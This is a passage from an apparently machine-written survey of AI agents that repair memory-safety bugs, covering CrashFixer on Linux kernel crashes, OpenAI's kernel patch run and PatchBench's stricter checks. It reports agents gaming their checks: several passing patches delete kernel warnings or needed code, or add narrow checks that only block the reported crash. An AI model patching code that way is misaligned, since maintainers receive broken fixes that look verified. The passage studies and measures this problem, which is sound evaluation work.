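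KASAN reports invalid memory accesses, and its reports have the same main parts as ASan's report on the image parser. Other detectors catch memory leaks, deadlocks and arithmetic errors. The kernel studies count all these errors together, so their success rates don't describe memory-safety crashes alone.

Testing a patch takes much longer for the kernel than for an ordinary program. The kernel has about 50,000 source files, and a full build on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors adds around 19 minutes to each attempt. The patched kernel then has to boot in a virtual machine so that a crash doesn't take down the agent's own machine. After that, the test runs the PoC program for up to ten minutes. At this speed, testing as many wrong patches as PatchAgent submitted for an average bug could take up to 18 hours.

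A clean run also proves less. Kernel code runs on several processors at once, and some bugs are races, which appear only if two threads reach the same data in an unlucky order. If an unpatched kernel crashes in a fraction `p` of all runs, the probability that `n` runs in a row end without a crash is

`(1 − p)^n`

If a race condition shows up in one run out of five, a patch that does nothing would pass five replays 33% of the time and ten replays 11% of the time.

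Functional tests could catch some bad patches, but the kernel has few fine-grained tests. It also has many rules that tests hardly cover, such as which lock a function must hold or what it may do while handling an interrupt. A patch can break one of these rules, pass the replay and cause a different failure months later.

The crash report often points to the wrong function. In one digital television driver, the report pointed to `dvb_create_media_graph`, which allocated memory that the kernel never released. The fix belonged in `dvb_media_device_free`, which should have released it.

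### kGym: faster builds and shorter traces

Many of the same researchers built kGym in 2024 to make experiments on such bugs possible. The platform builds a kernel with a given patch, runs the PoC program on several virtual machines in parallel and records whether the kernel still crashes. Its benchmark, kBenchSyz, has 279 old Syzkaller bugs, each with the developers' fix. Mathai and colleagues extended the platform into kGymSuite for their repair agent, CrashFixer.

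kGymSuite stores the compiled files for every kernel version in the benchmark, so after an edit it only has to recompile what changed. The developers' fixes touch 1.28 files on average, and most of a full rebuild is therefore wasted. With the stored files, a build takes less than three minutes. Before starting one, kGymSuite compiles just the edited files, which takes two or three seconds and eliminates patches with syntax errors.

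The other addition is an execution trace. CodeRover-S logs the functions that run on the PoC input, but in the kernel a single run can call functions more than ten million times. The crashed kernel also can't save its own log. kGymSuite gets around both problems in three steps:

1. It adds a log entry to the start of every function in the suspect files. The entries go into memory, because writing them to the normal kernel log made some of the test runs hang.
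2. When the kernel crashes, a second kernel starts, saves a snapshot of the memory and extracts the log from it. This worked for 255 of the 279 bugs.
3. It keeps only the entries from the crashing thread, finds the stretch that matches the crash stack, and extends it in both directions until the calls start to repeat or it reaches a limit of 200.

The short trace has 12 entries on average, compared with 2,400 for the whole thread, and loses little. It includes every function the developers changed for 127 bugs, compared with 137 for the thread's full trace and 104 for the crash stack. For almost half of the bugs with a trace, even the full trace leaves out at least one function the developers changed. The method excludes other files and other threads by design, which probably explains some of these omissions and means it helps little with races.

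### How CrashFixer uses a hypothesis

CrashFixer works in cycles. It first gives the model the crash report, the trace and the suspect files. The model writes several hypotheses, each with a likely cause and a plan for the fix, lists their strengths and weaknesses, and picks one. It then writes several patches for that plan, as exact text replacements with a reason for each edit. CrashFixer discards the patches that don't compile, and the model selects the one that best matches the plan. CrashFixer does a full build and runs the PoC program only for this patch.

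In an ordinary program, replaying the crashing input is a quick way to sort good patches from bad ones. With the kernel, a test can take over ten minutes while a model call takes seconds, so the model has to do more of the sorting itself.

If the kernel still crashes, the next cycle starts from the edited code and the new crash report. For the leak in the television driver, CrashFixer's first edit added the missing `kfree`, the kernel's version of `free`, but accidentally deleted another `kfree` call, which the second edit restored. However, a bad early edit stays in the code and can mislead every later cycle, so CrashFixer runs four separate series of up to four cycles, with each series starting from the original code.

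Mathai and colleagues added these features one at a time, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 117 bugs with the smallest source files:

| Version | Crashes resolved, of 117 (average of three runs) | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, compile and test | 34 | 32–36 |
| With a reason for each edit | 42 | 42–42 |
| With a hypothesis before the patch | 46.3 | 39–51 |
| With a choice between hypotheses | 48.3 | 47–49 |
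| With four separate series | 54.7 | 51–57 |
| With a choice of the patch closest to the hypothesis | 58.3 | 57–59 |

The one-step method from the original kGym study resolved 10. Letting the model test its patches and try again thus brought the largest improvement. The evidence that the hypothesis itself helps is weaker than Mathai and colleagues suggest, because the three runs with it resolved between 39 and 51, and the version without it always resolved 42.

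### Success rates by model

A crash counts as resolved if the patched kernel builds and the PoC program no longer crashes it within ten minutes. There are no functional tests. CrashFixer was also told which files the developers had changed, which is a large hint in a code base this large.

| Model | Smaller files, of 117 | Larger files, of 162 | All 279 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 58.3 | 65.3 | 44.3% |
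| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | 62.3 | 75.0 | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 | 101.0 | 63.7% |

These runs did not use the traces. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the traces raised the number of resolved crashes by about 15% on the larger files and made little difference on the smaller ones, where the model can more easily read everything. Runs with 2.5 Pro cost an average of $21.62 per bug in the group with smaller files.

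A later paper, *kAgent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a repair rate of up to 65% on the same benchmark with correct file hints and 54.5% when the agent has to find the right file itself. kAgent is very probably the revised version of CrashFixer. It goes through the same steps, and DAPLab's *kGym & kAgent* (2025), the project page of the Columbia University lab that developed both, lists the CrashFixer paper as kAgent's publication.

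### What the passing patches did to the kernel

Stopping a crash was often all that a patch achieved. Mathai and colleagues read the patches for 79 crashes that CrashFixer had resolved with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found 26 equivalent to the developers' fix. Another 12 addressed the right cause but differed in some way that mattered. The remaining 41, just over half, stopped the crash by removing or changing code that the kernel needs, which the researchers call amputation. (They use "plausible" for the 26 equivalent patches. By the definition used for the other studies, all 79 are plausible.)

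CrashFixer had a higher share of wrong patches than either agent in the lab study on the AI Cyber Challenge bugs, where patches also had to pass functional tests. The models and bugs were different, but a higher share would be expected when the only check is to build the kernel and replay the crash.

One of the good patches concerns the code that enlarges a region of a program's memory. In simplified form, the faulty lines were:

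```c
vma = vrm->vma = try_to_extend(vma);
if (!vma) {
    vrm_uncharge(vrm);        /* reads vrm->vma->vm_flags */
    return -ENOMEM;
}
```

If the extension fails, the first line sets both `vma` and `vrm->vma` to null. The clean-up function, `vrm_uncharge`, then reads through `vrm->vma`, and the kernel crashes. A null check inside that function would have prevented the crash but skipped the clean-up. CrashFixer instead stored the result only in `vma` and updated `vrm->vma` after the check, so the clean-up still had the old pointer. Developers were discussing the bug on the mailing list at the time and arrived at essentially the same change.

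This was one of two promising patches from a trial on about 30 open bugs. The trial can't provide a success rate because incompatibilities between the newest kernel and Syzkaller caused unrelated crashes even when a patch worked.

The other patch was for a Wacom drawing tablet driver that crashed when a device reported a packet length of zero. CrashFixer added a check in the function that allocates the buffer, while the developers added theirs in the calling function, right after the length is calculated. The two checks also return different error codes, "invalid argument" and "no such device". Mathai and colleagues consider both patches acceptable, but a maintainer may well ask for CrashFixer's check to be moved and its error code changed, because other programs receive the error code and later developers will look for the check where the length is calculated.

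CrashFixer's patch for the file system EROFS differs from the developers' patch in a way that has more serious consequences. The crash came from a symbolic link (a file that refers to another file) with a negative recorded length. The developers sent such links to the kernel's slower, general routine for links, while CrashFixer made the kernel return an error. CrashFixer found the right cause, but its patch changes what happens when someone opens the file.

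CrashFixer's clearest case of removing code rather than fixing the bug was deleting a warning in the code that sets time limits for network connections. Kernel developers place warnings at points that the program should never reach, and Syzkaller reports a crash if the program reaches one. The developers' own fix added the missing case so that the kernel handles it properly. Deleting the warning is much like turning off ASan to pass its check, and further fuzzing would not reveal the problem at that line.

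Maintainers therefore need to check that the crash is gone, why the new code is right, whether it keeps existing behaviour and whether it follows rules that no test enforces. CrashFixer's hypothesis and its reason for each edit could help explain why the code is right, if they are true. Review also limits how much time an agent can save. By the figures in *SoK: From Finding to Deployment*, about half of the wait for a confirmed kernel fix comes after the first patch, so even an instant patch would leave that half unless it also needed less review.

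### OpenAI's 948 kernel patches

In October 2026, OpenAI tried the whole process, from finding bugs to proposing fixes, on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that an unreleased model generated patches for 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in Linux. Such a vulnerability lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

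OpenAI's run began with 2,308 suspected flaws, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million*. The agents reproduced 1,724 of them in virtual machines. OpenAI then compared the exploitable cases and the fixes they needed, and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. Cases with the same fix seem to have counted as one, much as PatchIsland removes duplicates.

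In the last stage, agents draft candidate patches for human review, as Leong (2026) describes in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, and OpenAI's researchers check the results before forwarding anything to the maintainers. In OpenAI's summary, "validated" applies to the vulnerabilities, which the agents had reproduced. The figure of 948 is therefore a count of generated patches, and it doesn't show how many fix the root cause or even stop the crash.

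One person would need over 250 hours to review all 948 patches once, at the 16 minutes per patch that Wang and colleagues assumed. Kernel patches probably take longer to review than the ones in their study.

The run cost $1.2 million in model calls, or $1,279 per vulnerability. That covers finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching the bugs, so it isn't comparable to the $21.62 that CrashFixer spent on a crash someone had already found. It also excludes the reviewers' time. A July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 vulnerabilities for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost of producing a finding with a proposed fix therefore fell by more than half in three months, but reviewing one did not obviously become less work.

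At the end of the ten days that the run and its analysis took, the situation was as follows:

| State of the vulnerability | Number | Share of 948 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix merged into the kernel | 61 | 6.4% |
| Patch in preparation | 43 | 4.5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 31.5% |

These figures include bugs that kernel developers had found and fixed independently, so the 61 merged fixes can't be counted as 61 accepted agent patches. Nor can we tell from them how many of OpenAI's patches maintainers took unchanged, rewrote or ignored. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, with the most critical first, and ten days is a short time for kernel review, so a low share of merged fixes at that point is weak evidence about the quality of the patches.

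Some press coverage overstated how many vulnerabilities had been fixed. The kernel had fixes for 61 at the time, but Leong wrote that the model had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000, and the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, makes much the same claim.

### How kernel developers have reacted

OpenAI's patches reached maintainers who were already short of time. *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (Tom's Hardware) quotes them as "completely overwhelmed" by the bugs that AI tools find. Poor patches add to their work. One reviewer gave up his memory-management duties because of them, complaining that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much" (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). The mapping bug that CrashFixer fixed well was also in memory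 management, where a wrong patch can do a great deal of damage.

Other developers see a benefit. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, credits AI-written fixes with most of the progress in a recent version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, there were more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Maintainers have less work to do when a report comes with a good patch, which may be why the two groups of developers describe the influx of reports and patches so differently. In November, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported that Torvalds thought the worst might be over.

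Torvalds called a ban on agents "utterly stupid". Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that since October 2026, contributors to the Linux kernel no longer have to declare that they used a language model. Reviewers may therefore not know whether a person or an agent wrote a patch, and must judge it by its content.

Linux kernel developers used to prepare fixes for serious bugs in private, but they now fix bugs found with AI in the open and leave exploit details out of the commit, according to *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (Antipov, 2026). This is probably because other people's models could find the same bugs. The practice makes it harder for an agent to explain its patch, because the explanation has to convince a reviewer that the root cause is gone without revealing how to attack kernels that don't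 have the fix yet.

### Patch the Planet and CodeMender

In ordinary open-source projects, the companies behind the largest repair efforts also put a person between the agent and the maintainer. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that began in June with Trail of Bits, the security company that built Buttercup. Each collaboration starts with a conversation about what the project needs, which may be patches, better tests or help sorting reports.

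The engineers work with Codex and the security model GPT-5.5-Cyber. Before they report a bug, they reproduce the evidence, check the finding against the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the bug's severity. They then develop a patch and submit it in the form the maintainers prefer. OpenAI says the models are good at finding and patching vulnerabilities but also produce many false positives, which would reach the maintainers without these checks.

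Some of the tools could also make patches easier to check. One is differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to several programs that follow the same standard and looks for differences in their behaviour. The engineers used it to find bugs, but it could also reveal a change caused by a patch, such as the wrong colours in libavif. The agents wrote the code that connects the programs in days, a job that used to take weeks. The teams also wrote tests based on a project's specification. Such tests would address the main weakness of the kernel experiments if they were written before the agent started on a repair.

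By 22 June the programme covered 19 projects and had found hundreds of security issues, and maintainers had merged dozens of patches. OpenAI gives no reasons for rejections and doesn't report how many patches were submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Experienced engineers also reviewed the patches and could correct or drop bad ones, and many of the named projects, such as Sigstore and NATS Server, aren't written in C or C++. The merged patches are therefore evidence that agents and engineers can fix security issues together, but only weak evidence of how well an agent repairs memory errors on its own.

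Google similarly reviews CodeMender's patches for OSS-Fuzz. Each patch comes with a crash report, so the maintainer has no separate report to read, and would have had to deal with the crash anyway.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 covers the most urgent case so far, a set of critical vulnerabilities in PHP, which is written in C and runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release, while OpenAI and its partners contributed research and technical support and helped prepare protections before the details became public.

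## PatchBench: bugs whose cause lies off the crash stack

Maintainers still have to read agents' patches because a clean replay of the PoC input proves little. By September 2026, the replay was also nearly useless for ranking agents. That month, Shen and colleagues reported that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench, the benchmark used to evaluate DebugHarness, MemRepair and ContraFix. They doubted that Codex had repaired that many bugs, because the model might remember the developers' fixes from its training data or the patches might only block the crash. They built PatchBench to make it much harder for an agent to pass in either way.

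### How agents caught up with SEC-bench

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 898 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects. For each one, agents tried to rebuild the old version of the program, reproduce the crash and prepare a reference patch. They succeeded for 200, and the benchmark has since gained 100 bugs from OSS-Fuzz. It has no functional tests. A patch passes if the program compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the bug on the proof-of-concept input.

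In June 2025, the best agent repaired 34% of the original 200 bugs. In October 2026, *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) reported that its own system repaired 96.3% of all 300 bugs with DeepSeek-4.1-Flash and 89% with Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest of the three models it used. The agents had no network access, so they couldn't look up the fixes online.

Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgenticRepair* that scores on SEC-bench also depend on how the evaluator treats the program's exit code. The generous rule ignores it, the medium rule requires the value the benchmark expects, and the strict rule requires zero. A single-agent version of their system scored 56%, 55% and 30.5% under these rules. The strict rule fails a patch that makes a parser reject a broken file with an error, although that is often the right repair. Their full system, using GPT-5.2, scored 73.3% under the strict rule.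 Of its 80 failures, 53 were diffs that Git couldn't apply, so a better editing tool alone might have raised the score considerably.

### Do agents copy the developers' fix?

The bugs in SEC-bench and their fixes are public, so both may be in a model's training data. For one bug in the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. It wrote a different error message, added a comment and changed a loop bound.

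An ordinary text comparison could miss this resemblance, so Shen and colleagues designed a measure called DiffBLEU:

`DiffBLEU = 0.3 × B + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D`

`B` measures how many short sequences of code tokens in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch. `K` is the same with extra weight on keywords such as `if`. `S` compares the structure of the surrounding control flow, and `D` compares how data moves between variables. Before the comparison, the tool removes comments, replaces text and numbers with placeholders, and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. A patch with `B`, `K`, `S` and `D` scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively would get 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.76.

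Shen and colleagues treat patches that score above 0.75 as memorised. They chose this threshold using three security researchers' judgements of whether each of 100 patches by another model was substantially similar to the developers' patch. In a second set of 100, every patch above the threshold was substantially similar, as were 1.1% of those below it.

They then compared each model working as an agent with the same model working alone. Alone, the model received the code that the developers had changed but couldn't search the project or test anything:

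| Model | Agent | Above 0.75, model alone | Above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches exceeded the threshold, compared with 11% for the models alone. Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix.

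There is a simpler explanation, which the study can't rule out. If a bug needs one missing bounds check, there are only a few natural ways to write it. An agent can test its patches, so it should arrive at the right fix more often than a model working alone, and its patches would then resemble the developers' more often even if the model had never seen them. The three researchers judged only whether two patches were similar, not where the similarity came from. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the models' training data. (An agent can also find an answer left in the test environment, which has nothing to do with memory.)

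Comparing bugs from before and after a model's training cutoff is a more direct test. Lee and colleagues compared 15 bugs from each period. GPT-4o repaired 33% of the older bugs and 40% of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired 20% of the older bugs and 13% of the newer ones. They found no significant difference, but with groups this small they could have detected only a very large one.

Fu and colleagues found much less resemblance between agent and developer patches on SEC-bench. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either. For changed lines, the average was 0.12, and only 2 of 298 patches reached 0.70. However, this measure counts two lines as different even if only a variable name differs. Fu and colleagues also used a different agent and model. For changed files, the average was 0.58, so their agent often worked in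 the same files as the developers but wrote different code.

### Patches that stay on the crash stack

The other concern was that the patches might only block the crash. Of Codex's patches for SEC-bench, 81% edited a function on the crash stack, which is often the right place for the fix. But in 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug entirely outside the crash stack, and 64% of Codex's patches for these bugs still edited a function on the stack and passed.

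Some of these patches may be good alternatives, and some may also edit the right function. The one that Shen and colleagues examine in detail, for CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, is not a good alternative and does not edit the right function.

Wong (2022), in *Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args*, reported this bug with a single line of Ruby, which is equivalent to:

`"="[0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, **{}] = 0`

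The line tries to replace part of the string `"="` with the 0 on the right. The brackets contain 13 ordinary arguments and `**{}`, an empty set of keyword arguments.

mruby's compiler passes up to 14 arguments in separate registers, which are numbered slots for values. If there are 15 or more, it should pack them into an array and pass the array in one register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide which form to expect.

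This call has 13 ordinary arguments, plus the keyword set and the new value, which makes 15. When there is a keyword set, the compiler function `gen_assignment` has to start packing arguments into an array at 13 ordinary arguments, but it always started at 14, so it left these in separate registers. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments and used the number in the first register as the array's address. ASan reported a read at address 17, which is far too low for a real array.

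Wong's crash stack begins with `mrb_get_args`, the function that reads the arguments, followed by the string method and the virtual machine's main loop. As in the `no_peephole()` bug, the compiler had finished before the virtual machine started, so `gen_assignment` isn't on the stack. *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists `gen_assignment` as the function the developers repaired. In their commit to *codegen.c*, they explain that the compiler must also pack the arguments at 13 because two more follow.

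The agent instead added a check in `mrb_get_args` that the first register holds an array. This stops the reported crash but leaves two problems:

- Other functions in the virtual machine read arguments without this check. A similar assignment to part of an array, instead of a string, still causes an out-of-bounds read.
- If the first argument happens to be an array, the check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the method calculates its result from the wrong values without any sanitizer error.

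A variant input could reveal the missing check elsewhere, but only comparing the program's output with that of a correctly repaired version would reveal the wrong result. PatchBench uses both methods.

### Moving old bugs into new code

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects. Shen and colleagues built them from ARVO, the collection of old OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities, in seven steps:

1. They identify the functions that the developers' fix changed. If the fix changed a macro or a structure, they use the functions that refer to it during the crashing run.
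2. They record the call stack when the program first reaches one of these functions, and compare it with the crash stack.
3. They keep a bug only if the fix lies off the crash stack and the two stacks have a Jaccard similarity of at most one half.
4. They reverse the developers' fix to get an edit that puts the bug back. With a binary search, they look for the newest version of the project where this edit still applies, the PoC input causes the same error, and the original fix removes it.
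5. They change the code around the bug without changing what it does. They rename variables, rewrite loops, swap blocks and operands, and insert confusing code. They also make one larger change in each edited place, such as moving a condition into a new function.
6. They inspect the fix by hand and turn it into a reference patch for the new code.
7. They keep the task only if the project has a working fuzzer and a test suite that builds, and at least one test passes with the reference patch.

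The image parser would fail step 3 because `parse_image`, which contains the mistake on line 23, is on the crash stack. Suppose instead that the multiplication is in a helper called `canvas_size`. When the program reaches the helper, the stack contains `canvas_size`, `parse_image` and the harness. The crash stack contains `fill_row`, `fill_canvas`, `parse_image` and the harness. The two stacks share two of their five distinct functions, so the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4, and the bug would qualify.

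The distance between a bug's cause and the crash seems to matter for repair, even when the main check on a patch is replaying the crashing input. Shi and colleagues compared three agent systems on SEC-bench. Their own system's lead was smallest on heap buffer overflows, where the fix is usually near the crash, and largest on use-after-free errors and null dereferences, where the mistake often occurs much earlier in the program's execution.

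Step 6 matters because some recorded fixes don't repair the bug. ARVO lists a commit as the fix for a heap overflow in the graphics library Skia, but the commit only changes the width of a data type. The fuzzing harness then interprets the PoC input differently, so the input no longer triggers the overflow, which is still in the code. Shen and colleagues discard such bugs. More often, the commit does fix the bug but also contains unrelated changes, which they remove.

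### Four checks on each patch

To test a patch, Shen and colleagues need inputs that trigger the bug and inputs that don't. They generate both by fuzzing the unpatched program in two ten-minute stages. In the first stage, a directed fuzzer called ConcFuzz generates inputs that follow the PoC input's path up to some branch and then diverge. This stage finds a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug. The project's ordinary fuzzer then explores more widely and adds a median of four.

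An input goes into the crashing set if it triggers the sanitizer error in the unpatched program but not in the one with the reference patch. An input that triggers no error in either is benign. The agent never sees these sets, and its patch has to pass four checks:

- The program has no sanitizer error on any input in the crashing set, which includes the PoC input.
- It has no sanitizer error on benign inputs.
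- On benign inputs, it produces the same output as the program with the reference patch. Depending on the project, the output may be decoded values, parsed objects or the contents of files.
- It passes every unit test that the program with the reference patch passes.

Shen and colleagues compare the output with that of the repaired program, not the original, because a correct fix can change behaviour. In mruby, for example, an assignment whose first argument is an array gives the right result only after the fix. They also run this reference version three times and drop any input whose output varies.

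The guard on line 5 of the image parser could still pass. It changes the result only for images with more than 65,535 pixels, all of which crash the unpatched parser and so belong to the crashing set, where the output isn't checked. The guard fails only if that set contains an image with the inversion flag. The fuzzers may never save such an image because, like Kumushi's, they run on the unpatched parser.

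### Results for 11 agents

Every agent received the sanitizer report, the PoC input, the code and a limit of $5 per task, without web access. Atlantis could spend $5 on each of its four groups of agents, or $20 in total. A task counts as solved if the patch passes all four checks:

| Agent | Model | Solved | No crash on the PoC input | No crash on any crashing input | Passed the three checks of normal behaviour |
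|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.9% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
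| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 42.3% | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.0% | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.5% | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% |

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of the tasks and solved 45.3%, so scoring by replay alone would inflate the result by a factor of 1.83. It would also hide large differences between agents, since four of them stopped 96% to 98% of the crashes but solved 42% to 59% of the tasks. The top three are only five tasks apart, which is too small a gap to rank them.

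The three AI Cyber Challenge systems did worse than Codex and OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to designs made for weaker models. One Atlantis agent can edit only a single function, and another rewrites its whole patch from a template at each attempt. Buttercup's search component found no relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks, and the system produced no patch for them. RoboDuck ends a run if it can't apply a patch or if the model's confidence is too low, and its low score comes mostly from these missing patches. When RoboDuck stopped the crash, it solved the task 64% of the time, compared with 61% for Codex, though the tasks it finished may have been easier.

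Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 made little difference. Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, Claude Code's from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 44.1% to 46.4%. The $25 limit cut off at most 1.4% of any agent's runs, so most runs probably ended because the agent treated its patch as finished. The agents are told to fix the root cause, but the supplied test command only replays the PoC input. The result therefore doesn't show whether an agent would do better if it spent the extra money on finding its own variant inputs, as P2Patch does.

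No agent solved 67 of the tasks, or 31%.

### Why patches failed after stopping the crash

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check. Of these, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash site. The share was similar for Claude Code (47 of 87) and for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different arrays.

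Some patches prevented every known crash but left or introduced wrong behaviour. A loop in the 3D-model library assimp skipped a model's invalid faces without advancing a counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number and layout of the faces in the result.

Agents also passed the replay by deleting code. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by removing the whole block that extracts information from encrypted connections, so the program lost that feature. Deletion can be correct in other cases, such as removing the second `free` in a double free. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it also rejected valid inputs, though Shen and colleagues say that agents more often make their checks too narrow.

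The patches rarely introduced new memory errors. On average, 95.7% caused no sanitizer error on benign inputs, while 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% produced the right output. Without the output comparison, the average share of solved tasks would be 8.1 percentage points higher.

### Hard bugs and a single reference patch

Codex's 59.2% doesn't estimate how often it repairs a typical crash, because PatchBench contains only bugs whose fix lies off the crash stack. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix was off the stack in 92 of 300 tasks. The inserted code may also make PatchBench's tasks harder in ways that real projects don't.

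Yet Codex stopped the original crash in 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench and 97.2% on PatchBench. The fall to 59.2% comes entirely from the additional checks. Shen and colleagues didn't report running these checks on SEC-bench, so we don't know how many of the patches behind its 97.3% are good repairs.

The same comparison weakens the case that memorised fixes explain Codex's high score on SEC-bench. On PatchBench, none of its patches exceeded the DiffBLEU threshold, yet it stopped as many crashes. Memory may still have helped it write *correct* fixes on SEC-bench. The fall in similarity also doesn't by itself show less memorisation. About 40% of the patches by the three agents measured scored zero because they changed a completely different place from the reference patch.

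Comparing outputs with one reference patch can also reject a valid repair. In the libsndfile bug, a file with nine-byte blocks causes an overflow that ASan doesn't detect, so PatchBench would treat the file as benign. If the reference patch guarded the decoding loop and still opened the file, Kumushi's better patch, which returns an error, would fail the comparison.

To check whether the output comparison rejects valid repairs, Shen and colleagues read all 18 of Codex's patches that had failed only that test, and judged every one to be wrong. This is good evidence that it rarely does, although the review covers one agent and the reviewers had written the reference patches themselves. They don't report a similar review of patches that failed only the unit tests.

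The reference patch may be incomplete too. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in JavaScript engines and the Linux kernel, warns that strong agents may reach a vulnerability by paths that the developers' fix doesn't cover. PatchBench leaves out inputs that still crash the program after the reference patch is applied, so an agent gets no credit for blocking such a path.

Shen and colleagues checked accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the root cause unfixed. For Codex, that is about nine of 126 accepted patches, and rejecting them would lower its score to roughly 55%.

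The newest models with published PatchBench scores are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have appeared since. In November, GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), where agents both find and patch security bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3%, and the best model, Wonder, scored 80.4%. These modest gains don't suggest that newer models would solve most of PatchBench's remaining tasks, but the two benchmarks measure different things. PatchBench's tasks are now public, so future models may train on them. If they do, Shen and colleagues' method of moving and altering bugs can produce new tasks.

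## Maintainers' tests, leaked answers and the dispute over 1Password's study

Grading an agent's work in PatchBench required preparing a reference patch and two sets of inputs for every bug. Developers often supply a simpler check by adding a test in the same commit as a bug fix. The test records how they want the program to behave. A researcher can give an agent the code from before the fix, withhold the test, and then run it on the agent's patch.

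Hidden tests are an old idea in program repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study that kept the tests used for repair separate from a set written independently. It found patches that fitted only the tests used to make them, and patches by novice programmers had the same fault. Another group reran stored patches from the GenProg era and found some that passed their tests but broke the program. In the PHP experiments, the check on whether the PHP interpreter had passed its tests relied partly on the patched interpreter itself.

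### What a maintainers' test can catch

For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects, whose fixes each came with a test. (They are a different group from Lee and colleagues, who built SEC-bench.) They rebuilt each patched program, ran the PoC input ten times in case the crash was intermittent, and ran the project's existing tests. They then added the maintainers' new test and ran the tests again.

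One of the bugs is in PHP's `range()`, which returns a list of values from a start to an end. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```c
if (type_a >= STRING || type_b >= STRING) {
    if (type_a + type_b < STRING + STRING)
        goto numbers;
    /* read both arguments as strings */
}
```

PHP gives every type a number: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. The inner condition should catch calls in which only one argument is a string. A floating-point number and a string add up to 11, which is less than 12, so PHP treats both as numbers. But a floating-point number and an array add up to 12, the same as two strings, so PHP reads a value that isn't a string as a string and crashes.

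(Le and colleagues print the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, while the title of PHP's bug report has `range(9.9, '0')`. Both would fit if `range()` uses the array's number internally as a label for a single digit in quotes.)

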